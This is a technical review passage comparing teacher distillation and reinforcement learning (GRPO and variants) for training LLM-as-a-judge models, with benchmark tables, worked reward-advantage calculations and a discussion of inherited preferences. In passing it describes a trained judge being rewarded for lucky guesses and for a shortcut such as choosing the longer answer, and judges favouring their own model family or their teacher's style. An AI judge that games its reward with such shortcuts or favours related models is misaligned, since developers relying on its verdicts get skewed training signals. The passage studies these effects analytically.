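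A researcher could test for exposure bias separately by giving the judge the beginning of a judgment that contains a false statement, such as "49 is not a valid base", and counting how often it corrects the error before reaching a verdict. If the judge corrected the error less often after SFT than before, imitation would have made it worse at recovering from its own mistakes.

Another control is to train the student with SFT on its own correct judgments. If the student no longer got worse, that would show the teacher's text was involved, but not whether the problem was its unfamiliar wording or its poor reasoning, because this control removes both. Choosing between more and less surprising judgments from one teacher separates the two much better.

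## The second proposed cause: a ceiling set by the teacher

Xu and colleagues' other explanation is that distillation limits how well the student can perform. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would give the same verdict on every pair and so get the same score. If the teacher is hardly better than the student was at the start, even perfect imitation gains almost nothing. Xu and colleagues note that many popular chat models are weak judges of reasoning, so this limit would be low for many distilled judges.

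### How far the teacher was ahead

The table compares the teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with CompassJudger-7B before its new training. Scores are consistent accuracies, and the last column gives the teacher's lead as a number of pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Teacher | Untrained student | Teacher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ReasoningJudgeBench** | 1,483 | 38.84 | 37.76 | 16 |
| Multi-step | 598 | 48.66 | 34.95 | 82 |
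| Mathematics | 260 | 38.08 | 50.38 | −32 |
| Everyday | 325 | 28.92 | 32.62 | −12 |
| Specialist | 300 | 30.67 | 38.00 | −22 |
| **JudgeBench** | 350 | 52.29 | 49.14 | 11 |
| Knowledge | 154 | 51.30 | 45.45 | 9 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 48.98 | 45.92 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 60.71 | 73.21 | −7 |
| Coding | 42 | 52.38 | 38.10 | 6 |

On ReasoningJudgeBench, the student had very little to gain from the teacher. The category totals show that one model was right and the other wrong on at least 148 pairs, so the teacher's net lead of 16 could easily be chance (z is at most 1.3). Average accuracy over both orders was similarly close, at about 55.3% for the teacher and 53.4% for the student.

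The JudgeBench comparison is rougher because the two scores come from different prompts. Tan and colleagues tested the teacher with the Arena-Hard prompt, while Xu and colleagues tested the student with their own. When Xu and colleagues used the Arena-Hard prompt, the student scored 45.71, which would put the teacher 6.6 points ahead.

The results also differed widely by subject, which the totals don't show. The teacher was much better at multi-step reasoning and clearly worse at mathematics. Since the training questions came from a mathematics set and a logical reading set, a 7B judge was trained on part of the data to imitate a 70B model that was worse at the task than the judge itself.

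### Why a ceiling can't explain the fall

A ceiling close to the student's level is a good explanation for a missing gain. But after SFT the student scored 32.97 on ReasoningJudgeBench and 42.86 on JudgeBench, about six and nine points below its teacher. If the teacher's ability had been the only limit, the student would have ended up near the teacher's score. Something else must have pushed it below both the teacher and its own starting point. (After DPO, the student scored 38.84 on ReasoningJudgeBench, exactly the teacher's figure. This is presumably a coincidence, since it was almost six points below the teacher on JudgeBench.)

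The argument does predict a fall if imitation pulls the student towards the teacher in every subject, including those where the student was better. In the worst case, the student would drop to the teacher's level in those subjects and learn nothing in the others. It would then score 33.3 on ReasoningJudgeBench, which would account for the whole fall after SFT, and 47.1 on JudgeBench, which would account for about a third of the fall there.

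This explanation is worth checking, but the match on one benchmark is weak evidence for it. The SFT judge declined mainly in consistency, and its teacher was much more consistent. The student also saw only judgments with correct verdicts, so it was not copying the teacher's typical work. Xu and colleagues do not report the SFT judge's scores by category, which would help test the explanation. If the student was converging on its teacher, its scores should have fallen most in mathematics and held steady or improved in multi-step reasoning.

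### How labels let a student pass its teacher

The ceiling isn't strict either. When a script discards judgments with the wrong verdict, it adds information that the teacher didn't have.

Suppose a teacher judges 1,000 pairs. On 500 it checks the working, which gives the right verdict 80% of the time. On the other 500 it goes by how confident each answer sounds, which gives the right verdict 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 65%. The script keeps only the correct judgments, 400 from the first group and 250 from the second, so judgments made by checking the working make up 62% of the training data instead of 50%. A student that used the two methods in this proportion on new pairs would be right 68.5% of the time, 3.5 points more than the teacher.

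Even a perfect filter could raise this student's accuracy only to 80%, the accuracy of the teacher's better habit. Filtering changes how often the student uses each of the teacher's habits, but it can't add one the teacher never uses. It also doesn't help if all the teacher's habits are equally reliable. So the student's limit lies somewhere between the teacher's average accuracy and the accuracy of its best habit, and a developer can't tell where from the teacher's benchmark score.

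The original argument is much stronger when there are no labels, because a method that always prefers the teacher's judgment, such as *FairJudge*, also passes on the teacher's mistakes.

### Students that did better than their teachers

Xu and colleagues tested both RISE-Judge and its teacher, GPT-4o. On the mathematics part of PPE, which has about 2,500 pairs, RISE-Judge-32B scored 69.96 and GPT-4o scored 61.17, a gap far too large to be chance. Even the 7B version matched GPT-4o, at 61.21. GPT-4o still led overall on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, though, and imitation alone may not explain the mathematics result, since RISE-Judge's DPO stage used no teacher judgments.

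Yu and colleagues also compared the two judges by using each to train another model. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge ran a knockout tournament to find the two best and two worst, which the researchers used as DPO pairs. The model trained on RISE-Judge-32B's choices did better than the one trained on GPT-4o's. This test is closer to how developers use judges in practice, but it used a single internal model.

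A student can beat its teacher without any filtering if it fails to learn the teacher's mistakes. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trained a teacher on one AI judge's labels, then a simpler student on the teacher's outputs. When a different judge assessed the rankings, the student scored 0.771 and the teacher 0.577 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. The paper attributes this to the teacher having learned quirks of the first judge that the student was too simple to pick up. These models rank texts without writing any reasoning, so the result shows only that a student can surpass its teacher. A language model imitating written judgments may well copy quirks that a simple ranker would miss.

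In the Salesforce experiment, the same student scored higher than the teacher on ReasoningJudgeBench when trained with plain GRPO, mostly because it became more consistent. So neither the student nor the labels capped performance at the teacher's score.

### What a much stronger teacher changes

DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.53 on ReasoningJudgeBench, almost 21 points above the untrained student. If a student trained on reasoning from a teacher this strong still failed to improve, the teacher's ceiling would not explain it.

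A stronger teacher should also write better training text, because fewer of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the earlier calculation gives lucky guesses as 81% of correct verdicts for Llama-3.1-70B and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whose average accuracy was about 72%. For GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench, it gives 7%. The share in the Salesforce training data was probably lower than 81%, because weaker models had written most of the answers, which made the pairs easier to judge.

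The improvement would vary by area. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 points higher than the untrained student in mathematics and 30 points higher in multi-step reasoning, but only seven points higher in everyday reasoning and four in specialist subjects.

Even when the teacher sets a high ceiling, the student may not get near it. The RM-R1 judges, trained partly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 43.70 with 14 billion parameters and 46.39 with 32 billion. Both scores are at least 12 points below DeepSeek-R1's, so something other than the teacher's score limited these judges.

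GPT-4.1 would be a better replacement for Llama in a controlled test than DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning differs from Llama's in more than quality. GPT-4.1 is an ordinary chat model, and it scored 59.68 on ReasoningJudgeBench in Xu and colleagues' results. Distilling the same 10,000 pairs from GPT-4.1 into CompassJudger-7B, with every other setting unchanged, would show how much of the disappointing result came from a weak teacher. If the student still got worse, the teacher's ceiling could not be the reason.

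### What a student inherits besides accuracy

A teacher's text also carries habits and preferences that have nothing to do with the task. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to agree with one of two opposing groups, such as Democrats or Republicans, on survey questions. Each version then answered 5,000 questions from an ordinary test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They fine-tuned small models on those answers alone.

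They measured this with an agreement score, the share of a model's matching survey answers that agreed with the first group. The students of the two opposed teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers for every dataset, student model and type of survey question the paper compares. This happened even with mathematics solutions and in students from other model families.

The experiment suggests that a developer can't keep a teacher's preferences out of a judge just by choosing neutral subject matter, although Liu and colleagues deliberately gave their teachers strong opinions and their students were not judges. Checking whether verdicts are correct might not help either, since a teacher can judge a mathematics answer correctly whatever its opinions.

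Models can also share errors. If two models each fail a question 20% of the time and their failures are independent, both should fail it 4% of the time. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether 18 models from six families failed together more often than independence would predict, giving more weight to easy questions. They also counted how often two models chose the same wrong option.

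Models that shared more errors with another model were more likely to approve its wrong answers when judging it. The correlation was about 0.51 on general knowledge questions and 0.45 on mathematics. Kuai and colleagues name distillation and common training data as sources of shared errors, but they do not separate their effects. A distilled judge may therefore be least useful for checking its own teacher, because it may miss the mistakes they both make.

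### Preference leakage

The best-known experiments on inherited preferences concern the models being judged. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had all three teachers compare the resulting students.

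Let wᵢᵢ be the win rate that teacher i gives its own student, and wᵢⱼ the win rate that teacher j gives the same student. The excess for student i is

eᵢ = (wᵢᵢ − wᵢⱼ) / (wᵢᵢ + wᵢⱼ)

and the leakage score is the average of eᵢ and eⱼ. If each teacher prefers its own student 60% of the time, the score is (60 − 40)/(60 + 40), or 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students, equivalent to each teacher preferring its own student about 62% of the time. With Qwen students it was 27.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both Mistral and Qwen students. The score measures how far two judges differ, so a score near zero could mean that both judges were impartial or that both liked the same style.

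Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training text, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Writer of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| A different model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
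| A model from the same company but another series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that a preference can survive two rounds of distillation with almost no loss. When the teacher only chose between pairs of answers for DPO, the score was 5.2%, which suggests that most of the effect comes from SFT on the teacher's text. The smallest students showed the most leakage, and any share of teacher-written text in the training data caused some leakage.

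Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later run, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed instead.

Paraphrasing worked less well in a test against human preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues measured the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred models trained on its own text, then subtracted the rate of the opposite error. The gap was 17.8 points without paraphrasing and 18.7 with it. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

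The judges in these experiments were all ordinary chat models, not distilled ones, although the paper's definition of preference leakage covers both, since a judge trained on a teacher's text counts as related to that teacher. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses the problem in distilled judges. A judge distilled from GPT-4o might prefer GPT-4o's style, and then also favour every other model that learned from GPT-4o.

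### Judges that favour their own family

Later studies support part of this chain. They show that judges often favour models from their own family, even when the answers are not their own. This effect is easy to mismeasure, because a judge may prefer its own family's answers when they are in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges comparing answers from all four families. A naive measure made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

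The researchers therefore compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Familiarity may explain part of this. Judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. SFT makes a teacher's text more probable to the judge, so it could create the same kind of familiarity between a judge and an unrelated teacher. No experiment here tests that step directly.

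*Play Favorites* (2025) found a family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranking eight answers placed the two from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That figure includes judges ranking their own answers, so it overstates the preference for other models in the same family.

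None of this is likely to explain the lost accuracy in the Salesforce experiment. Both benchmarks pair answers from the same model, so a preference for one model family would have almost no effect on the results. For the same reason, a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that a judge has no such preference. A better test would use pairs with known labels, with one answer from the teacher and the other from an unrelated model. If distillation made the judge choose the teacher's wrong answers more often, without a similar increase for the other model's, that would show it had passed on a preference.

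### When the teacher's opinion is the target

Some judges have no standard to meet except agreement with their teacher. A company may want a cheap copy of a large judge whose verdicts it already accepts, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a stronger judge as the gold standard. By that standard, the student can't surpass its teacher, and every preference it inherits counts in its favour.

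A student's agreement with its teacher doesn't measure its accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 90%. The student is right on 70% of pairs if all the disagreements are new mistakes, and on 90% if they all correct the teacher's mistakes. The agreement score is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires independent labels.

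## Reinforcement learning on the judge's own judgments

A developer with reliable labels can train a judge without a teacher. The judge writes its own judgments, a script compares their verdicts with the labels, and training makes the judgments with correct verdicts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a simple rule computes the reward. It avoids both problems that might explain why distillation failed in the Salesforce experiment, since the judge trains on its own text and has no teacher to limit its performance.

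### One training step

Most judges trained this way use GRPO or a close variant. Take the pair about number bases, where B is the better answer, and a group of eight judgments. The judge writes all eight from the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Suppose six choose B and two choose A. The script gives the six a reward of 1 and the two a reward of 0. It then turns each reward R into an advantage:

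advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct judgment gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The update raises the probability of every token in the six correct judgments and lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. The updated model then judges other pairs.

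The advantages depend only on how the group splits:

| Correct judgments out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The rarer outcome produces a larger update, so a judge that usually gets a pair wrong learns a lot from its one correct judgment. When all the judgments in a group reach the same verdict, the judge learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the mean. The same is true with DPO.

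Unanimous groups are common. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to choose between computer programs, and had several untrained models judge each training problem eight times. An 8-billion-parameter model was unanimous on about 70% of the easy problems, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 38%. So more of the training data is wasted when the judge is already good. Larger groups help with borderline cases. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a pair, eight judgments are unanimous 43% of the time, and 32 judgments only 3%.

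Two safeguards stop the judge from changing too quickly. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the judge wrote it, and removes the incentive to change it further once the ratio of the two has moved by a set amount (20% for J4R). A penalty also discourages the judge from drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. Xu and colleagues set its weight to 0.0001, so it can hardly have restrained their judge.

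All the tokens in a judgment get the same advantage. If a judgment wrongly rejects 49 as a base but still prefers B for "trying more values", training reinforces the false statement as much as the rest of the text.

### Comparing judgments across answer orders

Plain GRPO can't easily correct the most common fault of these judges, their sensitivity to the order of the answers. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. Its judgments are all correct when the better answer comes first and all wrong when it comes second. GRPO treats the two orders as separate prompts with separate groups, so every judgment within a group gets the same reward. The judge therefore gets no training signal on the pairs where it is most biased.

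For J4R, Xu and colleagues therefore developed a variant called Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO). The judge writes 16 judgments for each order, and the script also calculates advantages over all 32 together. For the judge that always answers "A", half of the pooled rewards are 1 and half are 0, so its judgments get an advantage of +1 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. The update makes "A" more likely in the first order and less likely in the second. These changes largely cancel wherever the judge processes the two prompts in the same way, and the remaining effect depends on which answer is in which place.

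When the judge is almost certain of its verdict, the +1 and −1 produce only a weak signal. As with SFT, the push on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is very small if "A" already has a probability of 98%. Also, none of the judgments in the second order is correct, so the update can move the judge away from a bad judgment but not towards a good one.

EIS-GRPO adds the pooled advantage to the ordinary one. In this example, the judge is right in 12 of 16 judgments in one order and 4 of 16 in the other:

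| Calculation | Easier order: correct | Easier order: wrong | Harder order: correct | Harder order: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each order separately (plain GRPO) | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Both orders pooled | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum of the two (EIS-GRPO) | +1.58 | −2.73 | +2.73 | −1.58 |

Both parts were necessary. A judge trained with pooled advantages alone had a consistent accuracy of 49.14 on JudgeBench and 37.96 on ReasoningJudgeBench, almost the same as before training. Xu and colleagues explain that pooling gives too little credit to the rare good judgments in the harder order, because they are compared with the many good ones in the other order. That would explain slow learning, but it doesn't really explain why the judge learned almost nothing, since in the example every correct judgment still gets a positive push and every wrong one a negative push.

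With both parts, the judge scored 56.86 on JudgeBench and 45.04 on ReasoningJudgeBench, compared with 52.00 and 41.34 for plain GRPO. Running plain GRPO on every pair in both orders took twice as long and scored only 51.71 and 42.01. This suggests that linking the two orders matters more than including both.

Most of the gain is again in consistency, which EIS-GRPO was designed to improve by making the judge's verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the number of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 559 to 668, but the number judged wrongly in both orders also rose, from 458 to 526. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench and from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench.

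The method helped the general chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even more. Its score rose from 38.86 to 52.29 on JudgeBench and from 30.21 to about 41.7 on ReasoningJudgeBench, where average accuracy rose by about 3.5 points. Trained on roughly 10,000 pairs without a teacher, it outscored CompassJudger-7B, which was trained on about 900,000 examples. That comparison somewhat favours the Qwen model, because its training questions closely resembled part of the test.

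The scores for different group sizes raise a small doubt about how stable these results are. On ReasoningJudgeBench, groups of 16 and 24 judgments gave scores of 40.93 and 40.66, while groups of 32 and 64 gave 45.04 and 44.71. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs a large enough group. But the formulas give no reason to expect a jump of about four points between 24 and 32 and almost no change on either side, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the jump.

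### Fresh judgments against stored ones

The Salesforce comparison changed two things at once: the GRPO judge learned from its own text, and it kept writing new text as it trained. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison in one respect. They trained Llama models with GRPO on the same 22,000 pairs that an earlier Meta project had used to train a judge called EvalPlanner. EvalPlanner was trained offline, in two rounds of DPO with the judgments fixed before each round, whereas J1 was trained online, so each update used judgments the current model had just written.

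Only 5,000 of the pairs came from mathematics problems with known answers. The other 17,000 started from ordinary chat requests, where a script can't be used to check which of two answers is better. For these, a model altered each request slightly and answered the altered version. If the original request was for a packing list for Norway in January, the altered one might be for July. That answer was then used as the worse answer to the original request. Because the p
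airs were built this way, the label was known without a human or AI assessing quality.

The next table shows the 8B judges' results on the correctness part of PPE, which has about 12,700 pairs, and on JudgeBench. Average accuracy is the mean over the two answer orders.

| Judge | PPE: average | PPE: consistent | JudgeBench: average | JudgeBench: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 54.4 | 30.2 | 54.9 | 32.3 |
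| EvalPlanner, two rounds of DPO | 52.7 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 30.3 |
| J1, each pair in one order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 53.9 | 36.6 |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| J1, reward only if right in both orders | 58.3 | 43.9 | 58.5 | 45.4 |

Offline training made the small judge more consistent on PPE but slightly less accurate on average. Online training improved both, and its gain of more than four points in average accuracy on 12,700 pairs is too large to be sampling error. This is better evidence than the J4R results that reinforcement learning can make a judge more accurate, not just more consistent.

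The advantage was smaller for 70B judges. On PPE, with the responses shown in a single order, J1 scored 72.9 and EvalPlanner scored 70.2. J1 also led on JudgeBench, by 60.0 to 56.6, a difference of 12 pairs, but EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench.

The larger judge seems to have learned little about what people like from the constructed labels. On 10,200 pairs from PPE labelled with human preferences, the 70B judge scored 66.3, compared with 65.9 for the untrained model. The 8B judge gained about four points. An answer to the wrong request is a fairly crude kind of bad answer, which a large model can probably recognise without this training.

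The last row of the table shows another way to reduce order effects. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded a judgment only if the judge was also right with the answers swapped. This raised consistent accuracy on PPE by about five points and left average accuracy roughly unchanged. Unlike EIS-GRPO, this reward can't correct a judge that always says "A". Such a judge is always wrong in one order, so every judgment gets a reward of 0 and there are no differences in reward to learn from.

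They also used the same pairwise labels to train a pointwise version, which scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10 and gets a reward if the better answer of a pair receives the higher score. This 8B judge had a consistent accuracy of 57.7% on JudgeBench and 53.8% on PPE, well above the pairwise judges. But this measure favors pointwise judges and reward models, because they score each answer separately and so their verdicts can't change when the answers swap places. If ties count as half right, its average accuracy on PPE was 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judges'.

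One J1 experiment incidentally shows how much results can vary between runs. J1 compared a reward of 1 or 0 with a version that also penalised wrong verdicts. The two are equivalent in standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, giving identical advantages. Yet with the penalty, the score went from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench, from 73.4 to 70.8 on RM-Bench, and from 48.3 to 42.0 on a test of following detailed instructions. Unless unreadable outputs or an implementation detail caused these differences, gaps of about three points between versions of these judges may be random variation.

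A later version of *J1*, presented at ICLR 2026, adds a 32-billion-parameter judge trained for both pairwise and pointwise judging, which outperformed OpenAI's o3 and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches differently in *Think-J*. They start with a small set of curated judgments, then use either online training with a rule-based reward or offline training, which first requires training a separate critic model to pick good and bad examples.

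### A judge that runs code

None of these experiments compares reinforcement learning with and without prior training on a teacher's judgments. Xu, Chen and colleagues at Emory University and Google made that comparison for TIR-Judge, a judge that can write and run Python code, in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

One example shows why code helps. The task is to write a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B counted without code, got 23 for one answer and 20 for the other, and chose the wrong one. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second answer contained lower-case text.

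Access to code did not help by itself. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same tool without training it, its average pairwise score over six benchmarks fell from 70.0 to 67.1. They then trained two versions on about 26,000 labelled pairs:

- TIR-Judge-Distill first went through SFT on about 10,000 judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with correct verdicts, and then through reinforcement learning.
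- TIR-Judge-Zero began with reinforcement learning. The trained judge then wrote four judgments per prompt, and a script kept one that was correct, well formatted and free of code errors. The original model went through SFT on these judgments and then more reinforcement learning, and the researchers repeated this cycle.

"Zero" therefore means that there is no teacher, though the training still includes imitation. The reward multiplies correctness by the other requirements, so a wrong verdict gets 0. A correct verdict gets 1 if the code and formatting are also right, and 0.1 if either is faulty. Under J4R's rule, a wrong verdict in the right format still gets 0.5. The algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, also drops unanimous groups.

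These are the averages over the six benchmarks:

| Version | Pairwise, 4B | Pairwise, 8B | Pointwise, 4B | Pointwise, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 75.2 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 76.4 | 76.5 | 69.6 | 70.5 |

The version without a teacher scored higher at 4 billion parameters, and the distilled version scored very slightly higher at 8 billion. Given the variation between J1's runs, neither version was clearly better, so a developer without access to a strong teacher would have lost little or nothing. The teacher's level doesn't seem to have held back the distilled version, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same tool averaged 76.4 in the pairwise format, about the same as both 8B versions.

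The results differ by subject, which the averages don't show. At both sizes, the distilled judges were better at checking whether an answer follows instructions. On IFBench they scored 73.7 and 74.3 in the pairwise format, compared with 70.3 and 68.9 for the Zero versions. The Zero versions were better at mathematics, scoring 93.3 and 94.0 on that part of PPE, compared with 88.7 and 90.4 for the distilled judges. Similarly, on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, the 8B distilled judge led by 12.5 points on instructions and trailed by 11.4 on mathematics. Gemini's judgments may have contained useful ways of checking instructions that the students rarely found by themselves.

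Repeating the cycle gave TIR-Judge-Zero several rounds of reinforcement learning, while the description of TIR-Judge-Distill mentions only one. Some of the apparent benefit of doing without a teacher could therefore come from more training.

### Choosing between programs

This method suits code because unit tests can label any number of answers automatically. In *JURIST*, the judge compares candidate programs for a problem in pairs. Each comparison gives one program a vote, and the program with the most votes wins. The score is the share of problems for which the winner passes every test.

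Qin and colleagues tried GRPO and three preference optimisation methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO). Without the paper's additional weighting method, a GRPO judge with 1.7 billion parameters scored 83.4% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems. Judges with 14 billion parameters scored 81.7% with DPO, 83.2% with KTO and 81.7% with ORPO. The small judge started from Qwen3 and the larger ones from the older Qwen2.5-Coder, so we can't tell how much of the small judge's higher score is due to GRPO and how much to the starting model.

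The stages of the small judge's training are more informative:

| Stage | All 131 problems | 61 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.0 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B | 79.9 | 62.0 |
| After an initial round of SFT | 82.4 | 67.2 |
| After GRPO | 83.2 | 68.5 |
| GRPO with learned weights | 84.4 | 71.5 |
| Perfect choice | 87.0 | 75.4 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement, and plain GRPO added less than a point. The judge's choice matters on only 31 of the test problems, because all the candidate programs pass on 83 others and none pass on the remaining 17. The gain from GRPO is equivalent to one more problem solved. The scores are averages over five evaluation runs, but each comes from a single trained judge.

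The learned weights are the paper's main contribution. The training problems are older and easier than the test problems, and weaker models wrote their programs. Qin and colleagues therefore set aside a small set of newer problems with programs from stronger models. After each update to the judge, the method gives more weight to the categories of training problems whose updates also reduce the judge's errors on the newer set. The weighting added another 1.4 points overall and 2.6 on hard problems in a test with ten evaluation runs. Just adding the newer problems to the training data did not help.

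On hard problems, the small judge's best run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 73.8%. One pass over the benchmark cost $0.23 with the small judge and $106.48 with Claude. Training also shortened the small judge's average judgment from about 5,700 tokens to 1,200, whereas J4R's judgments became nearly 50% longer.

### What the method costs

**Correct labels matter even more here than in distillation.** A wrong label reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If the judge is right about a mislabelled pair in six of eight judgments, those six get an advantage of −0.58 and the two mistakes get +1.73. With 32 judgments and a single mistake, the mistake gets +5.57. When a teacher's verdict must match the label, mislabelled pairs often drop out of the SFT data because a good teacher disagrees with the label. GRPO has no such filter and will train on the pair whenever the judge's verdicts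 vary. This sensitivity to wrong labels explains why so much of the work uses mathematics, code and other questions with answer keys.

Even with perfect labels, the reward doesn't distinguish a sound judgment from a lucky one, and neither does the script that filters a teacher's judgments. But GRPO compares judgments with each other. Suppose that on some pair the judge checks the working half the time and guesses the other half, and that checking gives the right verdict 80% of the time and guessing 50%. The group's average reward is 0.65. A judgment based on checking gets an average advantage of +0.31, and a guess gets −0.31. Individual lucky guesses still get a boost, but over many judgments the penalties for wrong guesses outweigh those boosts. SFT on filtered judgments has no such correction, because the filter removes the guesses that failed.

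The correction works only if the judge sometimes already behaves in the better way. On pairs where it can only guess, the updates from lucky and unlucky guesses cancel on average but add noise. A shortcut that is right on more than half of the training pairs, such as choosing the longer answer, gets a positive advantage on average, so GRPO will strengthen it.

**GRPO takes much more computation than SFT**, although how much more depends on what one counts. In one pass over J4R's 10,000 pairs, the judge writes and then learns from 320,000 judgments, while the SFT student learned from at most 10,000. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, and the comparison with the frozen copy adds another forward pass. On that basis, GRPO needed about 50 times as much computation as SFT on the same pairs.

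But distillation also required running the teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is ten times the size of the student and wrote 200,000 judgments for the SFT and DPO data. If these were about as long as the student's, writing them took slightly more computation than the whole GRPO run. Distillation has the advantage that the teacher's judgments can be reused for any number of students, while GRPO has to generate new ones for each.

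Training a small judge costs little, with or without learning the weights. Qin and colleagues' plain GRPO run took 13.3 hours on two A100 processors, or about $53 at the rental price they quote, and learning the weights added 2.7 hours. They updated only a small set of added parameters, which saves memory. J4R and TIR-Judge each needed a machine with eight newer processors.

**Training on reasoning can make a judge worse at other things.** Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested J4R on three benchmarks unrelated to mathematics or logic:

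| Benchmark | CompassJudger-7B: before | CompassJudger-7B: after EIS-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: before | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: after EIS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH (helpfulness and safety) | 83.26 | 77.83 | 72.40 | 76.47 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 70.00 | 67.69 | 50.77 | 62.69 |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 64.23 | 66.91 | 51.82 | 60.83 |

The finished judge lost more than five points on HHH, while the general chat model improved on all three. Xu and colleagues conclude that a strong judge loses some general ability when it is specialised, while a weak one can easily improve on everything. The HHH percentages are consistent with a test of 221 pairs, so the loss is about 12 pairs and could be partly chance. But the loss conflicts with the forgetting experiments, where reinforcement learning left other skills almost unchanged. Those experiments started from general chat models, and a specialised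 judge evidently has more ability to lose in further training, whatever the method. The obvious remedy is mixed training data like TIR-Judge's, which covers chat and safety as well as reasoning.

### Whether the judge learns anything new

It is unclear from the results so far what reinforcement learning adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could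 solve.

If this holds for judges, reinforcement learning is also limited, but by the student model instead of the teacher. Xu and colleagues use this argument to explain why their method worked better when it started from CompassJudger-7B than from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their explanation, a model that already produces more good judgments gives the training more to select from.

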